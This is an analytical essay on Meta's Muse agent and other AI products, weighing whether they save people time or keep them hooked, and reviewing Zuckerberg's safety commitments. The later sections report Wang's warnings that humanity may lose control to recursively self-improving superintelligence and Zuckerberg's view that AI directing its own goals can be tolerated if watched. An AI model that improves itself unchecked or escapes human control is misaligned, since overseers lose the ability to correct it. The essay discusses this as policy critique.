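| Muse's bookings, forms, emails and checkout | Finishes tasks | Takes work off people's hands |
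| Meta AI's travel plans | Finishes tasks | Several agents give a better answer faster |
| Vibes | Prompts return visits | Lets people create and rework videos |
| Chatbots that message first | Prompts return visits | Lets people continue with topics they like |
| AI characters | Prompts return visits | People want different personalities from AI |
| Muse's unprompted suggestions | Either | Muse acts on what matters to the user |
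| Requests for approval | Either | Users stay in control |
| Shopping mode | Either | Offers ideas from creators and communities people follow |
| Reels and posts in answers | Either | Gives context from people the user cares about |
| AI on glasses | Either | Keeps people present with others |

Muse's suggestions are the hardest to judge, because the same function can produce very different messages. If Muse tells a user that a flight they wanted has become cheaper, the interruption is welcome and leads to a decision. If it writes on a dull Sunday to propose three new hobbies, it is acting much like the chatbots in the leaked guidelines. Users can choose how proactive Muse should be, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. This control is useful, but the default matters a great deal because most people never change default settings.

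Users can also name their agent and pick an avatar, and The Verge's tester chose a purple cat. An avatar like this is probably harmless, but in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots made people sadder to end conversations and did not seem more helpful. Meta lets people customise how Muse communicates, so some will make their agents much warmer than others.

One of Meta's examples connects Muse directly to a feed. Muse can turn a recipe from a Reel that someone saved on Instagram into a shopping list. This fits Wang's claim if it helps people cook recipes they would otherwise only save. It also gives them a practical reason to keep watching and saving Reels. Both effects are likely, but without data it is impossible to tell whether people would spend more or less time on screens overall.

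The shopping mode has a similar problem. It helps someone who needs a desk by Saturday find one nearby and stop looking, but it also lets people who don't need anything browse a brand's products in a grid for as long as they like.

Meta argues for its glasses mostly by comparing them with phones. Bosworth said his glasses let him film his children and still be fully with them, because he had no phone between himself and them. But the glasses also put an assistant within reach when a phone would have stayed in a pocket, and the Ray-Ban Display model has a small screen in the lens. A fair test would count how often people turn to the AI as well as how long they look at a phone. Muse did not run on the glasses when it launched, and Meta said only that support was coming soon.

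### What Meta counts as success

The figures Meta publishes about its AI products mostly measure use. It has reported retention and weekly growth for Vibes and the number of monthly users for Meta AI. In October 2026, it also reported that time per person on Meta AI had doubled. It has never published a figure for time saved or goals achieved with its AI.

Zuckerberg told analysts that 10 million people had set up the Muse agent, more than twice as many as Threads had at the same stage. Threads is an odd comparison for a product meant to save time, because it is a social feed that succeeds when people read it a lot.

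About a quarter of Muse's users use it every day, a figure that is hard to interpret. A low share of daily users is a bad sign for a feed, but for an agent it could mean either that people have given up on it or that it is doing their errands without daily input. Daily use is just as ambiguous, because a daily user may approve one email each morning or talk to the agent for two hours.

The shopping figures come closer to measuring completed tasks, since an order has a clear end, but people may regret what they ordered. Eligible purchases through Muse come with free returns, so the share of goods that people send back would be a rough measure of regret. If people returned things they bought through Muse more often than similar things they bought themselves, that would suggest the agent was pushing them into purchases. Stripe and Meta could compare the two rates from their records, without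 surveying anyone.

In October, 2.5 million people (a quarter of 10 million) used Muse daily, while 3.64 billion use Facebook, Instagram, Messenger or WhatsApp each day, about 1,450 times as many. The product that best fits Wang's claim was therefore a tiny part of what Meta offered, although it was only six weeks old and available in just two countries.

Bosworth told Kantrowitz that an assistant that is embedded in someone's life and doing well creates a connection "that requires a lot of value from a competitor to go replace". That advantage helps explain why Meta wants so many people to start using an agent soon. Bosworth meant to describe good service, and he may have, but he also described lock-in. Lock-in weakens the threat that users will leave, which Wang relied on in New Delhi.

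### The August essay and what followed

Zuckerberg's essay of 10 August 2026, published by Meta, made four commitments relevant to Wang's claim. By December Meta had clearly delivered one of them, an agent that works around the clock. Zuckerberg introduced the agent, Muse, in September, saying it "works 24/7 to get things done for you", according to The National (2026), and it does keep working after people close the app.

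The second commitment was to define alignment as helping people achieve "their goals, not ours". The design of Muse partly reflects this definition. Muse asks users what they want and lets them decide which accounts it can access. Meta also keeps conversations with Muse out of its advertising systems. Helping someone spend less time on Instagram would be the most convincing evidence that Meta puts a user's goals ahead of its own, but none of the examples in the launch announcement involves this.

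The definition also doesn't specify which goals count. A man who plans to go to bed early and then asks his agent for funny videos at eleven has two conflicting goals. If the agent always follows the latest request, it will help him act on impulse every night. If it refuses, it overrides his request, and Zuckerberg objects strongly to AI that imposes a company's values on people.

One reasonable solution is for the agent to ask him in the morning what it should do if he changes his mind later, and then follow that instruction. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most people set limits on their own use when given a convenient way to do so. Muse already stores people's plans and long-term goals, so Meta could offer this with little new technology. Meta would lose some advertising revenue each time the agent followed an instruction to limit use.

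Zuckerberg's third commitment was a fully private mode, which Meta planned to deliver as the confidential version of Muse by the end of 2026. The less private version that people received in September kept each user's agent and data separate from other users', but Axios reported that Meta could use people's queries unless they opted out.

Full privacy would have a drawback that Zuckerberg does not discuss. In New Delhi, Wang said Meta could monitor overall trends in how people use its AI to spot risks. If Meta can't read conversations, it can't use them to learn how to keep people talking, but it also can't notice that someone has been asking the same anxious question every night for a month. Meta would probably still know how often people open the app, but it would have to ask users to volunteer their records, as researchers do, to learn what happens inside it.

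The fourth commitment was to give Meta's independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg wrote in August that Meta "is implementing" this. Meta's announcement of Muse four weeks later described its security in some detail but did not mention the board.

This arrangement may have little effect on overuse, even when it is fully in force. The essay discusses cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI at length, but not compulsive use. Zuckerberg also controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so the directors who would check him owe their seats to him. He acknowledges in the essay that Meta is founder-controlled, and says he does not think he should be the only person deciding how to release superintelligence. A board that took the promise of "their goals, not ours" literally could ask before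 each release for evidence that Meta was keeping it, which would make the promise much easier to check.

### Wang on "handover"

On 22 November 2026, Wang wrote again about what AI is for, in a long post on X. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had just guided Claude through a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and published it, solving perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Wang wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that what people did in the next year would have great consequences.

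*Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that keeps making itself more capable without limits. He found it just as hard to imagine people controlling an AI a thousand times smarter than they are in every field. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", he wrote. He wanted technology that would give all humans "greater agency and empowerment".

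He also criticised his own industry. According to IANS's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026), he called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left to solve. He said a good outcome would require the whole industry to act in ways "meaningfully different" from its default path.

The post was gloomier than Zuckerberg's essay, in which he expressed surprise that people developing AI were so "filled with doom". Zuckerberg also wrote that an AI directing its own goals is not inherently harmful as long as people overall keep the balance of power, though he wanted labs to watch such systems carefully. Wang's doubts about control are harder to reconcile with that view. In a later reply, Wang stressed what they had in common, saying that he was proud of his and Zuckerberg's safety work and that Zuckerberg had called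 on all labs to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve people, not to let AI improve itself.

In the passages that Giella and IANS quote, Wang doesn't mention screens, habits or Meta's apps, and he neither repeats nor withdraws his claim about getting people hooked. He is talking about losing control of a society, which is a much larger problem than a person losing control of how they spend an evening.

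The post extends the February claim in one respect. In New Delhi, Wang said personal superintelligence would make people more active, but people can be active and still be hooked. The post's standard of agency is more demanding, because people who can't put an assistant down have lost some agency. If Wang applied that standard to Meta's own products, Muse would have to let people control how much they use it, as well as what it buys.

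That standard would also raise questions about features that complete tasks for people, which otherwise look like the best evidence for Wang's claim. An agent could choose someone's insurance, holiday and birthday presents, each with a tap of approval, and save that person many hours. Whether the person has gained agency depends on whether they still make the choices they care about. A man who hates comparing insurance loses nothing by letting an agent do it. But if he approves his mother's present without looking at it, he has given up a personal choice. The executives who worried about reflexive approval had noticed a smaller version of this problem.

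Wang's post is also hard to reconcile with his argument for trusting Meta. In February he said competition would make the company behave responsibly, but in November he said the industry, which is intensely competitive, needed to change direction. In his essay, Zuckerberg explains how competition can cause the problem, since a lab that doesn't let its AI use a lot of computing power to improve itself will fall behind labs that do.

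The two positions can be reconciled. Competition might protect customers from an assistant that serves them badly, because they can drop it, but not from living in a society run by other people's AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, answered Wang's warning by calling on Congress to rein in the leading labs and ban superintelligence. Wang himself had asked the whole industry to behave differently, which no company can bring about by following its own incentives.
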